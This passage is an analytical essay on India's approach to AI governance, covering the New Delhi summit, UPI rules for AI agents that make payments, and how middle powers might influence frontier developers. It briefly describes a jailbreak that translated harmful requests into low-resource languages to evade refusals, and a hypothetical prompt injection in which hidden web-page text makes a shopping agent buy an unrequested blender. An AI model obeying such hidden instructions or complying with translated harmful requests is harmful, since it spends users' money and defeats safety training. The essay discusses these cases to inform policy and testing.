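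The committee also recommended a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. This approach has worked in aviation, where pilots report near misses more readily if they aren't punished. By contrast, EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. India's version might collect more reports about a malfunctioning welfare system, but companies could choose not to report.

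India has binding rules for one kind of AI output, synthetic content such as deepfakes. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, points to an amendment to the rules for internet intermediaries that covers this content and shortens the time platforms have to remove unlawful material. The amendment took effect on 20 February 2026, during the summit. Platforms must now label synthetic content and obey an official removal order within three hours instead of 36. They must also attach an identifier to the file where they can, which is an example of the techno-legal approach. A platform that breaks the rules loses its legal protection from liability for what its users post. Three hours is very little time to check whether an order is lawful, so a cautious platform will probably remove the material before checking.

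In 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, told organisations to report certain cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. A bank would have to report a hack of its fraud detector, but not an error by the detector that wrongly froze a thousand accounts, because no attack was involved.

### The AI Safety Institute

The government announced India's AI Safety Institute in January 2025. It operates through a central office and a network of universities. The committee wanted it to test systems, draft standards, study emerging risks, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Kenya was a founding member of that network in November 2024, but India was not. The institute has no power to demand a model from a developer or to stop a release. Sector regulators such as the Reserve Bank remain responsible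 for enforcement.

That division of labour suits a bank's fraud detector, because banks have a regulator, but a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. If such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the institute might discover it but could only advise other bodies, and none of the sector regulators has an obvious duty to act. The committee did list loss of control over AI among its risks. It recommended human oversight at critical points and automatic cut-offs where machines act too fast for people to follow, but these measures would apply to whoever runs a power grid or a trading system. The Guidelines set no threshold, such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations, above which a developer must test a model.

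The committee was more specific about combining AI with public infrastructure. It argued that poorer countries cannot afford to deploy AI widely on their own, and that identity databases, data exchanges and payment systems would make it cheaper. It also wrote that using such infrastructure can ensure that AI services have privacy, transparency and security built in. The infrastructure does not guarantee these protections, however. Logging people in through Aadhaar gives a benefits chatbot a reliable identity check, but does not make its answers more accurate.

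### The New Delhi summit

India presented its approach internationally at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The summit's declaration came out on 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration.

The number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration depends on the date. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations on the day it was adopted. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

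The Delhi AI Declaration, which NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* reproduces in full, rests on the idea that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. It covers seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing power and data. Its endorsers took note of a voluntary charter for spreading AI resources more widely. On safety, they pointed to voluntary measures led by industry and to a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that countries can adapt. They did not ask developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and they set no limits on what a model may do.

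Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They promised to share what they learn about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and other matters. They also promised to evaluate how well models work in many languages and local settings (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*).

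In Seoul in 2024, companies made commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to get them to set their own red lines for worrying capabilities and plan what they would do if a model crossed them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI signed, but only one Chinese developer did. Keeping the Seoul commitments might require a company to hold back a model, whereas keeping the New Delhi ones mostly means publishing statistics and test scores.

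### Did India widen the agenda or dilute it?

The first argument that India widened the agenda concerns who attended. Nidhi Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* traces the AI summits from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley, through networks of safety institutes at Seoul and public-interest questions in Paris, to adoption and development in New Delhi. A health ministry in Zambia has more reason to attend a summit on adoption and development than one on the earlier topics. Most governments will encounter AI as buyers and users, and they would have had little to say at summits that discussed only bioweapons.

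Language testing also matters for safety, though it is rarely described that way. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to comply with harmful requests by translating them into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This worked because the model's training to refuse had been far more effective in English. A developer that takes its New Delhi promise seriously would check for the same weakness in Hindi and Amharic, but the promise covers only how well models work in each language and does not commit anyone to test refusals.

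Those who think India diluted safety can cite the summit texts. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The same companies came to New Delhi with better models, but governments obtained nothing from them on such harm. Fortune reported that the week produced few binding commitments and that some who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance left with mixed feelings. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the summit a success and cited more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment pledges, which suggests that investment was what the hosts had wanted most.

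Both accounts are right about the text, but the dilution began before the New Delhi summit. The 2025 Paris summit had already moved away from frontier risks, and the United States still refused to sign its declaration. In New Delhi, a White House adviser said his government rejected global governance of AI altogether, so a demanding text would probably have lost the American endorsement. India could still have asked more of the companies, which wanted access to its very large market. In return, the government asked them for usage data and language tests.

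### Taking no side

India has long preferred not to take sides in technology disputes. In 2019 it declined to sign a G20 declaration in Osaka on the free flow of data across borders, which the United States, the EU and China all signed, because it wanted room to make its own rules and thought the talks belonged at the World Trade Organization. During the week of the AI summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. Six months later it proposed a repository of public software to BRICS, whose members include China and Russia. *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (Krishnan, 2025) distinguishes the Guidelines from the approaches of the EU, China and the United States.

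India's habit of not siding with either the United States or China has helped it gather signatures. It can get both to endorse a text because neither regards it as the other's agent, and it can offer software to governments that would hesitate over a Chinese network. But this habit makes it harder for India to promote strict rules on frontier models, because they would restrict American and Chinese companies and India would have to push for them against the wishes of one or both governments.

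### Language tools, chips and data

India is more likely to export AI tools than AI rules, and its government is building several of these tools. Bhashini, its language platform, provides speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech for use in other services. The chatbot for PM-KISAN, the farm payment scheme, uses Bhashini to let a farmer ask a question aloud in Odia. Software turns the speech into text, translates it for the program that finds the answer, then translates the answer back and reads it out. A mistake at any step can change the answer, and a farmer who cannot read has no easy way to notice.

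The government also rents computing power to start-ups and researchers at subsidised rates. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and was aiming for 100,000. AIKosh, its public library of data and models, grew from about 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 by the following February. Organisations that contribute data to AIKosh keep control over who may use it.

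Four start-ups were receiving help to build Indian foundation models in the first phase. The government covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, partly as grants but mostly in exchange for shares. This gives it leverage over model developers. It could require them to pass a safety test to get subsidised chips, or use its shares to ask for one. The committee recommended giving developers access to computing power for safety testing, but did not propose making the subsidy conditional on testing.

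Officials often describe such systems as AI for the public good and compare them to Aadhaar and UPI. But while a country can run the identity software MOSIP on fairly ordinary servers, an AI model needs costly chips to answer each question. This matters for exports because a government that adopts an Indian language model must either buy the chips or send its citizens' questions to a computer in India. If it sent the questions to India, it would lose much of the independence that attracted governments to MOSIP.

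The Indian industry also relies on foreign suppliers. NPCI has trained its own model on Indian financial data for an assistant that helps UPI users with disputes and payment mandates. Construction World's *NPCI And Nvidia To Build Sovereign AI Layer For Payments* reports that NPCI plans to develop the system further with software and models from Nvidia, the American chip company.

### AI agents that pay through UPI

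India's infrastructure comes closest to enforcing rules on AI in payments. An AI agent is software that takes a series of steps on its own, such as comparing prices, choosing a product and buying it. Because an agent needs a way to pay, whoever runs the payment network can decide which agents may pay, how much, and on what terms.

Indian law makes it awkward for AI agents to make payments, because the Reserve Bank wants proof that the customer approved them. Its September 2025 guidelines require at least two checks for a digital transaction, such as a known phone and a PIN, according to Bloomberg's *India Issues New Rules to Thwart Digital Payments Frauds* (2025). An agent that asks for a PIN each time saves the customer little effort. The customer can instead approve a limited amount in advance, as Indians already do for subscriptions.

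UPI Circle lets an account holder share limited payment access with a relative, and on 8 October 2025 NPCI extended it to devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Agentic Payments on UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the conditions. NPCI must first authorise the software. The account holder then links it to her UPI app with two-factor approval, and can link up to five. The software may pay only merchants in India. Payments are limited to 5,000 rupees (about $53) each and 15,000 rupees a month, with a total limit of 5,000 rupees on the first day. Her bank checks the identity of the device and the user before each payment.

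These caps limit how much money a faulty agent can lose. Five devices linked to one app can spend at most 75,000 rupees (about $790) a month between them. Losing that much would be serious for most Indian households, but the maximum loss is known, which is not true under most AI rules. Because the bank applies the caps, they hold whichever company made the agent and however capable it is.

| Rule | What the payment system can enforce | What it leaves to people |
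|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Only approved and linked software can pay | Whether the account holder understood what she was handing over |
| Limits | Amount, monthly total, merchants in India only | Whether she wanted what the agent bought |
| Liability | A record of who paid whom, and through which agent | Who bears the cost of a bad purchase |

Liability is the weakest of the three. Suppose the account holder asks her agent to buy rice, and a shop's web page contains hidden text telling any agent that reads it to add an expensive blender. Such text can fool some agents. Her bank sees an approved agent, a real merchant and an amount below the limit, and pays. Bar and Bench's *UPI on Internet of Things* notes that under UPI Circle the account holder remains liable. NPCI's circular requires a way to resolve disputes online and compensation for failed transactions, but this transaction did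 not fail.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested the system. In October 2025 OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay began a private test with NPCI, in which users authorised an agent in advance to spend up to a set limit (PYMNTS, *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India*). By February 2026 a closed group of users could order groceries through Anthropic's Claude, with automated payments of up to 15,000 rupees (Patil, 2026, *NPCI & Anthropic Test AI-Driven Shopping*). To take part, the two frontier developers had to follow an Indian payment network's rules, but those rules covered only the payments, not what else the models could do.

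Private companies then moved faster than NPCI. In June the payment company Pine Labs launched a protocol that lets a customer authorise an agent once, after which the agent chooses, negotiates and pays without asking again. The first service to use the protocol was Gullak, a platform where an agent can buy gold when the price reaches a target (*Pine Labs’ AI Agentic Payment Protocol for UPI* (2026)).

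NPCI prepared a national standard, the Unified Agentic Protocol, which is meant to register AI agents, check that a person has authorised them, record the limits of that authority and determine who is responsible if an agent exceeds them. Three people familiar with the plan told Reuters that it would include spending limits, audit trails and a liability framework, but they gave no details of the framework (Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Allow AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*). The protocol would draw on UPI Circle and on a feature that sets money aside for several later payments, which banks cap at 10,000 rupees for up to 90 days.

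The launch of UPI's AI protocol was set for 10 September 2026 at a trade fair in Mumbai. Late the evening before, the industry learned that NPCI had put it on hold while it waited for clearance from the Reserve Bank. According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), the open concerns were user protection, liability when an agent goes rogue, and governance. NPCI was expected to spend a few months addressing them and then apply again. In late October, executives from Visa, Amazon Pay and the payment company Juspay were still calling for clear rules on authorisation, authentication and liability (Business Standard, *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, 2026).

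The delay suggests that some of India's power over AI lies in the central bank's ordinary powers over payments. The Reserve Bank could hold the protocol back because changes to UPI need its permission. The Guidelines advise regulators to avoid compulsory approvals unless they are necessary, yet the most effective restraint on AI in India this year was a compulsory approval. The committee did plan for regulators to use their existing powers, though this use was not in the spirit of innovation over restraint.

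A working protocol could eventually go further and regulate the model's behaviour at the point of payment. Since agents would have to register, NPCI could refuse any agent whose developer had not shown that it resists hidden instructions on web pages. A record of what the customer asked for and what the agent did would also make liability easier to decide, and the developer might have to pay when its agent ignored the customer's instructions. NPCI has announced no such test, and it would have to be careful about favouritism because it also runs a payment app.

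### Has anyone abroad taken this up?

Few of India's AI tools or rules have reached other countries. The main example is Sarvam's commercial work on Sinhala models in Sri Lanka, which is at an early stage. Bhashini's best prospects are probably also in neighbouring countries, because it already serves Tamil, Bengali, Nepali and Urdu, which are official languages there. Swahili and Amharic would need new recordings and training, and an American or Chinese company might well have a better product by the time India had supplied them.

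The payment rules for agents apply only within India, as NPCI's circular excludes cross-border payments. A foreign central bank that wants such rules can also turn to protocols from Visa, Mastercard or Google, and Nirav Kamdar of Amazon Pay warned in October against assuming that one protocol would dominate. India would have an advantage in countries that already license UPI's technology. If NPCI's international arm offered Namibia or Peru an agent protocol as an upgrade, agent registration and spending caps would come with it by default, and the local central bank would set the size of the caps.

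A government could endorse the New Delhi declaration without changing anything at home, so endorsement does not count as adoption. India's new rules on deepfakes may have the best chance of being copied. Bangladesh's regulator borrowed India's previous rules for social media companies within a year, without needing any Indian software.

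## Can countries without frontier models influence the companies that build them?

Countries without frontier models have some influence over the companies that build them through large markets, purchasing rules, supplies the companies need and skilled testing institutes. Digital public infrastructure adds almost nothing to that influence. An identity register or payment network can control how people use AI in a benefits office or a shop, but developers determine what a model can do before any ministry sees it. In late 2026, the newest promises about the strongest models came from talks between the White House and six American companies. On the public record, no coalition formed around digital infrastructure has changed a government's position on AI safety in the UN, the G20 or BRICS.

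### What developers decide before anyone logs in

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge body of text and code well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. If the finished model can find flaws in software or explain how to grow a virus, every product built on it inherits that ability. Schwab and colleagues add that no single application shows the full range of a model's abilities. A chatbot that answers farmers' questions about seed subsidies may run on a model that can also write code to attack a bank.

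The ministry and the payment network control only their own services. They cannot stop someone from using the same model to plan an attack, because that requires neither a Fayda number nor a UPI account. If the developer has published the weights, the attacker can run the model on his own computers and train away its refusals.

Identity checks can help control who gets access to a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its strongest models. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A digital ID that proved nationality might have let some customers keep using them. India's Aadhaar would not have helped, because foreign residents can also hold one. Even an ID that did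 prove nationality would only have helped Anthropic comply with a US order.

### How infrastructure could serve each kind of safety rule

The operator of a shared system is well placed to assess one systemic risk, dependence on a single supplier. If most banks on UPI came to rely on the same company's model to detect fraud, NPCI could find out by asking its members, and the central bank could require a fallback. Schwab and colleagues count such dependence as systemic if it could damage a whole sector, but Britain's was the only competition authority they found monitoring the market for these models. Payment records are no use, however, for judging whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

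Digital public infrastructure can provide a realistic setting for evaluating models. A ministry could run a chatbot on thousands of old benefit claims and compare its answers in each language with what officials decided. Testing for dangerous abilities requires other resources. In a human uplift test, for example, evaluators compare how far people get with a harmful task with and without the model's help. Schwab and colleagues found this test in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and the UK AI Security Institute's account of its methods. This test requires biologists or security experts and the developer's cooperation, which infrastructure such as an identity register does not provide.

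Payment operators can enforce prohibitions on use, as NPCI does with its spending caps for AI agents, but not bans on capabilities, because they never see models before release and cannot block them.

Infrastructure could help most with incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues point out that every reporting duty they found requires one organisation to report on its own affairs. No body in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining the reports, so a fault that causes a few odd errors at each of fifty banks could go unnoticed. A payment network could spot it because all the payments pass through one system. If agents had to register with NPCI, as its postponed protocol proposes, NPCI staff could see that one company's agent was overpaying at many banks and tell the developer. Developers would probably want to know. But the network would miss the incidents that worry safety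 researchers most, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment in a laboratory, because they involve no payments.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence of what middle powers have done about general-purpose models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in nineteen jurisdictions and the EU. They included only original texts that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that dealt with a risk specific to such models. They divided each text into provisions, usually one per section, and recorded each provision's safety function, who had to act and whether it was binding.

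When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded that result to distinguish countries with no rule from countries nobody had checked. AI models proposed many of the classifications, and a researcher checked each against the source. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Laws, guidelines, strategies and bills | 101 |
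| Provisions serving at least one of the four functions | 382 |
| Binding provisions | 85 (22 per cent) |
| Evaluation provisions | 136, of which 6 are in binding law |
| Prohibitions | 127: 90 on uses, 24 on capabilities, 13 on outcomes |
| Provisions on reporting serious incidents | 27, of which 3 place a binding duty on an AI provider, all in EU law |

The EU and Brazil together have more than half of the binding provisions, and ten jurisdictions have none. India has twenty provisions in nine documents, but only one document, the February 2026 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content, is binding.

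Of the provisions on assessing systemic risk, 46 per cent assign the assessment to a public authority. Fewer than a quarter require the results to go to a named authority, so a company that assessed its own model could usually keep the findings private.

Evaluation provisions are common but weak. Ninety of the 136 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and most name a kind of test without saying what would count as passing. Schwab and colleagues state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their chapter on evaluation lists an article of South Korea's AI law as a second binding provision that applies to them. Korea may therefore be an exception, though its law has a high threshold and small fines. Even EU law doesn't require developers to bring in an outside tester.

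Prohibitions mostly concern uses of AI. About half of the 90 bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the 24 bans on capabilities. Lawmakers found it easiest to extend bans they already had, such as those on sexual images of children or on election fraud. The researchers found one prohibition on helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking, though an international campaign for AI "red lines" has agreed on both categories. More than half of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach.

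Ten jurisdictions have no incident-reporting duty of their own. India has five provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but none applies to the company that built the model. Two are the guidelines on cyber incidents from the government's computer emergency team. One requires online platforms to report material involving certain crimes. The other two are proposals for the penalty-free national database and a similar reporting scheme in finance. Under the finance scheme, a bank clerk's report of a malfunctioning chatbot might reach the Reserve Bank, but the company that built the chatbot would not have to explain the incident.

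Schwab and colleagues took their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They counted texts but did not observe how officials use them. A Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding AI law seems to matter less than the totals suggest. They also left out defence and voluntary company promises. Even so, their count would have found binding duties on developers in places like India, Singapore and Kenya if they existed.

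### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, a January 2026 essay for AI safety campaigners, Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to regulate how American and Chinese companies develop AI. Many of these campaigners work in middle powers, hoping to influence the United States from outside through the EU's market rules, lobbying or a treaty. Leicht counts rules on market entry as regulation of development, because a company that cannot afford to build a separate model for Europe must change how it builds its only model.

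He thinks the approach has failed by its own standards. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and he expects the companies to enlist the US government against any part of it that becomes a real burden. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is an effective tool, but doubts that it adds enough to California's transparency law to justify the effort. He sees no way that Washington would let a UN agreement on red lines dictate its AI policy.

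Leicht also expects regulating these companies from abroad to get harder. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded because technical officials negotiated it while few politicians were paying attention. Heads of government now treat AI as a strategic matter, and the White House watches for foreign rules on American technology firms.

He adds that the attempt does harm. In American politics, it ties AI safety to European regulation, which many voters and officials dislike. At home, campaigners ask their governments to use their limited influence over the United States on a global cause, and ministers stop listening to them on other subjects. He cites a paper by two safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, that raises the possibility of middle powers threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He considers the paper honest about what it would take to stop American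 development, but thinks no government could be persuaded to adopt the idea.

Instead he wants campaigners to help middle powers with deployment, for example by strengthening defences against criminals who use AI, preparing for a future in which money now paid as wages goes to American companies, and reducing the risk that sudden shifts in power lead to war. He thinks that if these countries became stronger, they might one day influence development too. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues more positively that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

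Digital public infrastructure matters much more under this advice than it does in the pursuit of frontier rules. A country with working identity and payment systems can put AI into public services faster, and it can add spending limits and appeals to those systems.

The disagreement is about whether the EU could make an unwilling American company do something expensive. Events since January support Leicht's view. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems again, and the June order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users. But the EU did not delay the duties for model developers, and it has been able to enforce them since August. Nobody will know who is right until the AI Office orders a large developer to hold back or change a model.

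### Finishing the rules at home

Schwab and colleagues agree with part of Leicht's case. Most of what the twenty jurisdictions they cover have written already concerns deployment in banks, public offices and online platforms, so governments have largely made the change he recommends. They disagree with his pessimism about the rest. They argue that a government could close many gaps without waiting for a treaty. It could give its testing institute the power to act on its findings, appoint someone to look for breaches of a ban, or add a deadline and a penalty to a reporting duty.

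The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, set conditions on certain commercial uses of AI in its 2023 data protection rules. In 2026, its data protection commissioner added a scheme for accrediting outside certifiers to check that those conditions are met.

Financial regulators have the easiest job, because banks depend on them for licences. Of the study's 55 recommendations from bodies with the power to enforce them, fifteen are in four sets of guidance for financial firms. The Reserve Bank of India could write such guidance too, but so far it has only a committee's report, which recommends independent audits and red-teaming (paying people to attack a system to find its weaknesses). The bank has already held back NPCI's protocol for AI agents using its ordinary powers, so a binding rule on the AI that banks buy would be a modest step.

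Such rules would apply to banks but not to the developers of the models they use. If India instead gave its AI Safety Institute the power to demand a frontier model for testing, a developer could refuse. The government would then have to back down or cut Indian companies off from a model they use every day. Leicht expects governments to avoid this confrontation. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could record serious incidents in the categories the EU's code uses and share them with the EU's AI Office, which can act against the developer. The country's influence would then depend on European officials considering its evidence.

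### Markets, purchasing and chips

A government can set conditions on its own purchases without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI gives officials check sheets that suppliers must complete. Officials verify the system before it goes into use and check it again after a major update to the model. These requirements apply only to companies that sell to the state. Leicht accepts conditions that require the same evidence from every supplier, but objects to those that favour domestic suppliers. Schwab and colleagues found no conditions favouring domestic suppliers in the documents they studied.

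Countries that run MOSIP could write a shared checklist for any model that connects to their identity systems. It would cost little, and a developer could use one set of test results for the Philippines, Ethiopia and Morocco. But these governments probably spend far less on AI than Japan's does, and a developer who disliked the terms could do without their business. The checklist would work best if developers could complete it with evidence they had already produced for someone else.

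Brookings proposes that richer middle powers, including Europe, Japan and South Korea, coordinate their public procurement through binding, reciprocal commitments. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care who controls the equipment. The aim is to give these countries' own companies reliable customers, so that the countries keep some choice even while they depend on American or Chinese suppliers. This would mean preferring trusted suppliers, which is close to what Leicht warns against.

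Others focus on supplies that the developers need. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, published a plan in which middle powers host data centres, invest in AI companies and keep the option of selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In return, they would demand access to the best models. The plan includes kill switches on American data centres, so that allies could destroy them if Washington broke its promises. It is addressed to Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and does not list identity or payment systems as sources of leverage.

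In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposed a milder bargain. A country would build a large data centre in one to two years, and in return the developer would promise customers there the same access to its models as American customers get. He preferred deals with the companies to deals with the US government because they would give the companies a reason to lobby against restrictions. He estimated that building a competitive frontier model instead would cost a group of middle powers about $500 billion over four years.

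These plans would mainly give countries access to the models, and only secondarily a say in how safe they are. Forethought also wants the most powerful systems trained to refuse to help one country crush others. But a government that has traded a data centre for equal access has little left to offer in exchange for safety tests. India has a very large market, but it has no equivalent of the equipment that only Dutch or Japanese firms can supply.

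### Brokers between the blocs

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes a subtler kind of influence. She argues that because even developers cannot fully explain modern AI models, governments rely on procedures such as audits and certificates to decide whether to trust them. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims, so a third country known for competent checks could certify systems for both sides or translate one side's rules into terms the other accepts. Tran calls countries in this position "technological swing states".

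Her three cases show different skills. South Korea delays and hedges. It won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories after the US tightened chip controls. Singapore cooperates with each side on particular subjects and offers certification schemes that both can use. In Tran's account, India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift discussion of AI from precaution and security towards development and inclusion, and later negotiators kept that language.

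The theory is attractive, but the Korean case doesn't test it. Washington granted the waivers because the world needs Korean memory chips, and the waivers protected Korean sales without changing any safety rule. The Indian case does concern norms, but Tran says she has no full theory of cause and effect, and other governments had their own reasons to talk about development. If she is right, India's influence drew attention away from the dangers of frontier models, which was a success for Indian diplomacy but didn't help anyone trying to limit those models.

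The room for brokers is also shrinking. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft letter from the US State Department on Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that India joined in February. Under the draft, according to Brookings, governments could not combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target was apparently a Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation launched in July with 29 founding members. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. India's planned software repository for BRICS is an unlikely target for now because it contains no AI rules, but a BRICS scheme for certifying AI models might well become one.

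### Singapore's tests and the institutes

Singapore exports AI Verify, which is much closer to a safety norm than identity software is. It is a testing framework with free software that a company can use to check its own AI system against a list of principles and produce a report. The government open-sourced the code in 2023. The original tools tested conventional prediction models, and Singapore later added others for large language models, including a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on them.

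MOSIP gives engineers a way to register people, while AI Verify gives them tests they can run, based on somebody's opinion of what a good AI system should withstand. Schwab and colleagues note that AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits to name specific technical attacks. Singapore's 2025 framework also includes pre-release questions about help with weapons of mass destruction. In the sample, only EU documents do the same. AI Verify is voluntary, and a company testing its own system can choose tests it expects to do well on. Still, a ministry in Nairobi could already ask a supplier for an AI Verify report, and India has no equivalent document it could ask for.

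Testing institutes are the most direct link between middle powers and frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities, tries to get round their safeguards, and measures how much they help an attacker. It has no legal right to do this. Companies submit models because a competent outside check is useful to them, and perhaps because refusing would look bad. Britain's expertise has given it more access to the development process than most of the countries in the study have gained by drafting laws.

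The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Kenya helped to found under an earlier name. Membership gives Kenya a place in discussions about how to test models that it could never afford to build. But Schwab and colleagues warn that in arrangements like this the better-funded partner tends to choose the agenda and the methods. Access to models is also fragile. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research report that developers often give them only days with a model.

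India's institute could follow Britain's example if it hired enough specialists, and India has plenty of engineers. The institute would probably do best to study a subject that others neglect, such as whether models still refuse dangerous requests in Hindi, Bengali or Swahili. MOSIP's partners would have good reason to care about the results.

### The accord in Washington

The largest new commitments on frontier models in late 2026 came from the United States, which hosts most of the developers. On 29 September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and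 industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the vice president's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The companies set deadlines on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the end of the year, each will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. They will also announce by then how they plan to introduce controls, including some that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

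These promises have obvious gaps. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The published commitments do not mention sharing results with foreign governments. Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but for now a company could withdraw.

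Even so, the accord calls for an outside auditor, which the EU's binding law does not. This suggests that the strictest rules need not come from abroad, and it supports Leicht's view that Washington will accept controls on American companies when it writes them itself. An earlier American order, described in Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), asked developers to let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, also voluntarily. Users in other countries may benefit if these checks lead to safer models, much as Kenyans may benefit from tests done for Europe, but their governments have no say in the checks.

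A middle power could try to make the accord harder to abandon. If Japan's purchasing officials asked for the auditor's report, or the EU accepted it as evidence only when the auditor was independent, a company that let its promise lapse would lose customers. This seems a more promising use of a large market than trying to impose separate rules.

### The UN, the G20 and BRICS

India got the term "digital public infrastructure" (DPI) into G20 and UN texts, but governments dealt with AI separately in both. In the G20, they mainly reaffirmed older AI principles. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members put DPI under an objective about closing digital divides and AI governance under a different one. Under the AI objective, they agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue. Nothing in that arrangement suggests that countries with a shared interest in identity and payment software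 bargained together over AI.

Brazil led on AI within BRICS. The 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro produced a leaders' statement on AI governance that called for the UN to take the central role. India proposed a software repository a year later. Because China belongs to the group and has frontier developers, a BRICS agreement on testing dangerous models would matter a great deal, but shared payment software is unlikely to produce one.

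Many developing countries have also had little chance to shape the rules. No African or South Asian state helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the only binding treaty on AI. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, see national and regional strategies as the most hopeful response. Their main example is the African Union's AI strategy of July 2024, which groups risks into environmental damage, faults such as bias and poor data protection, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Its priorities are close to those of the New Delhi summit, but the African Union developed them with its own experts, through a regional body that long predates MOSIP's use in Africa.

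The countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample that are also India's digital infrastructure partners offer a rough check on whether adopting Indian software also means adopting Indian views on AI safety. Peru is building a payment platform on UPI's software, and its only measure on frontier models is a criminal law. South Africa, a MOSIP partner, withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026. Nigeria is moving its population register to MOSIP, and its digital economy bill would impose compulsory assessment duties on companies that supply AI and require a regulator to accredit auditors. Kenya has agreed to adopt DigiLocker, India's document wallet, and its AI bill would go further by creating a commissioner with enforcement powers. Neither bill has passed, but both are much closer to the EU's approach than to India's voluntary one.
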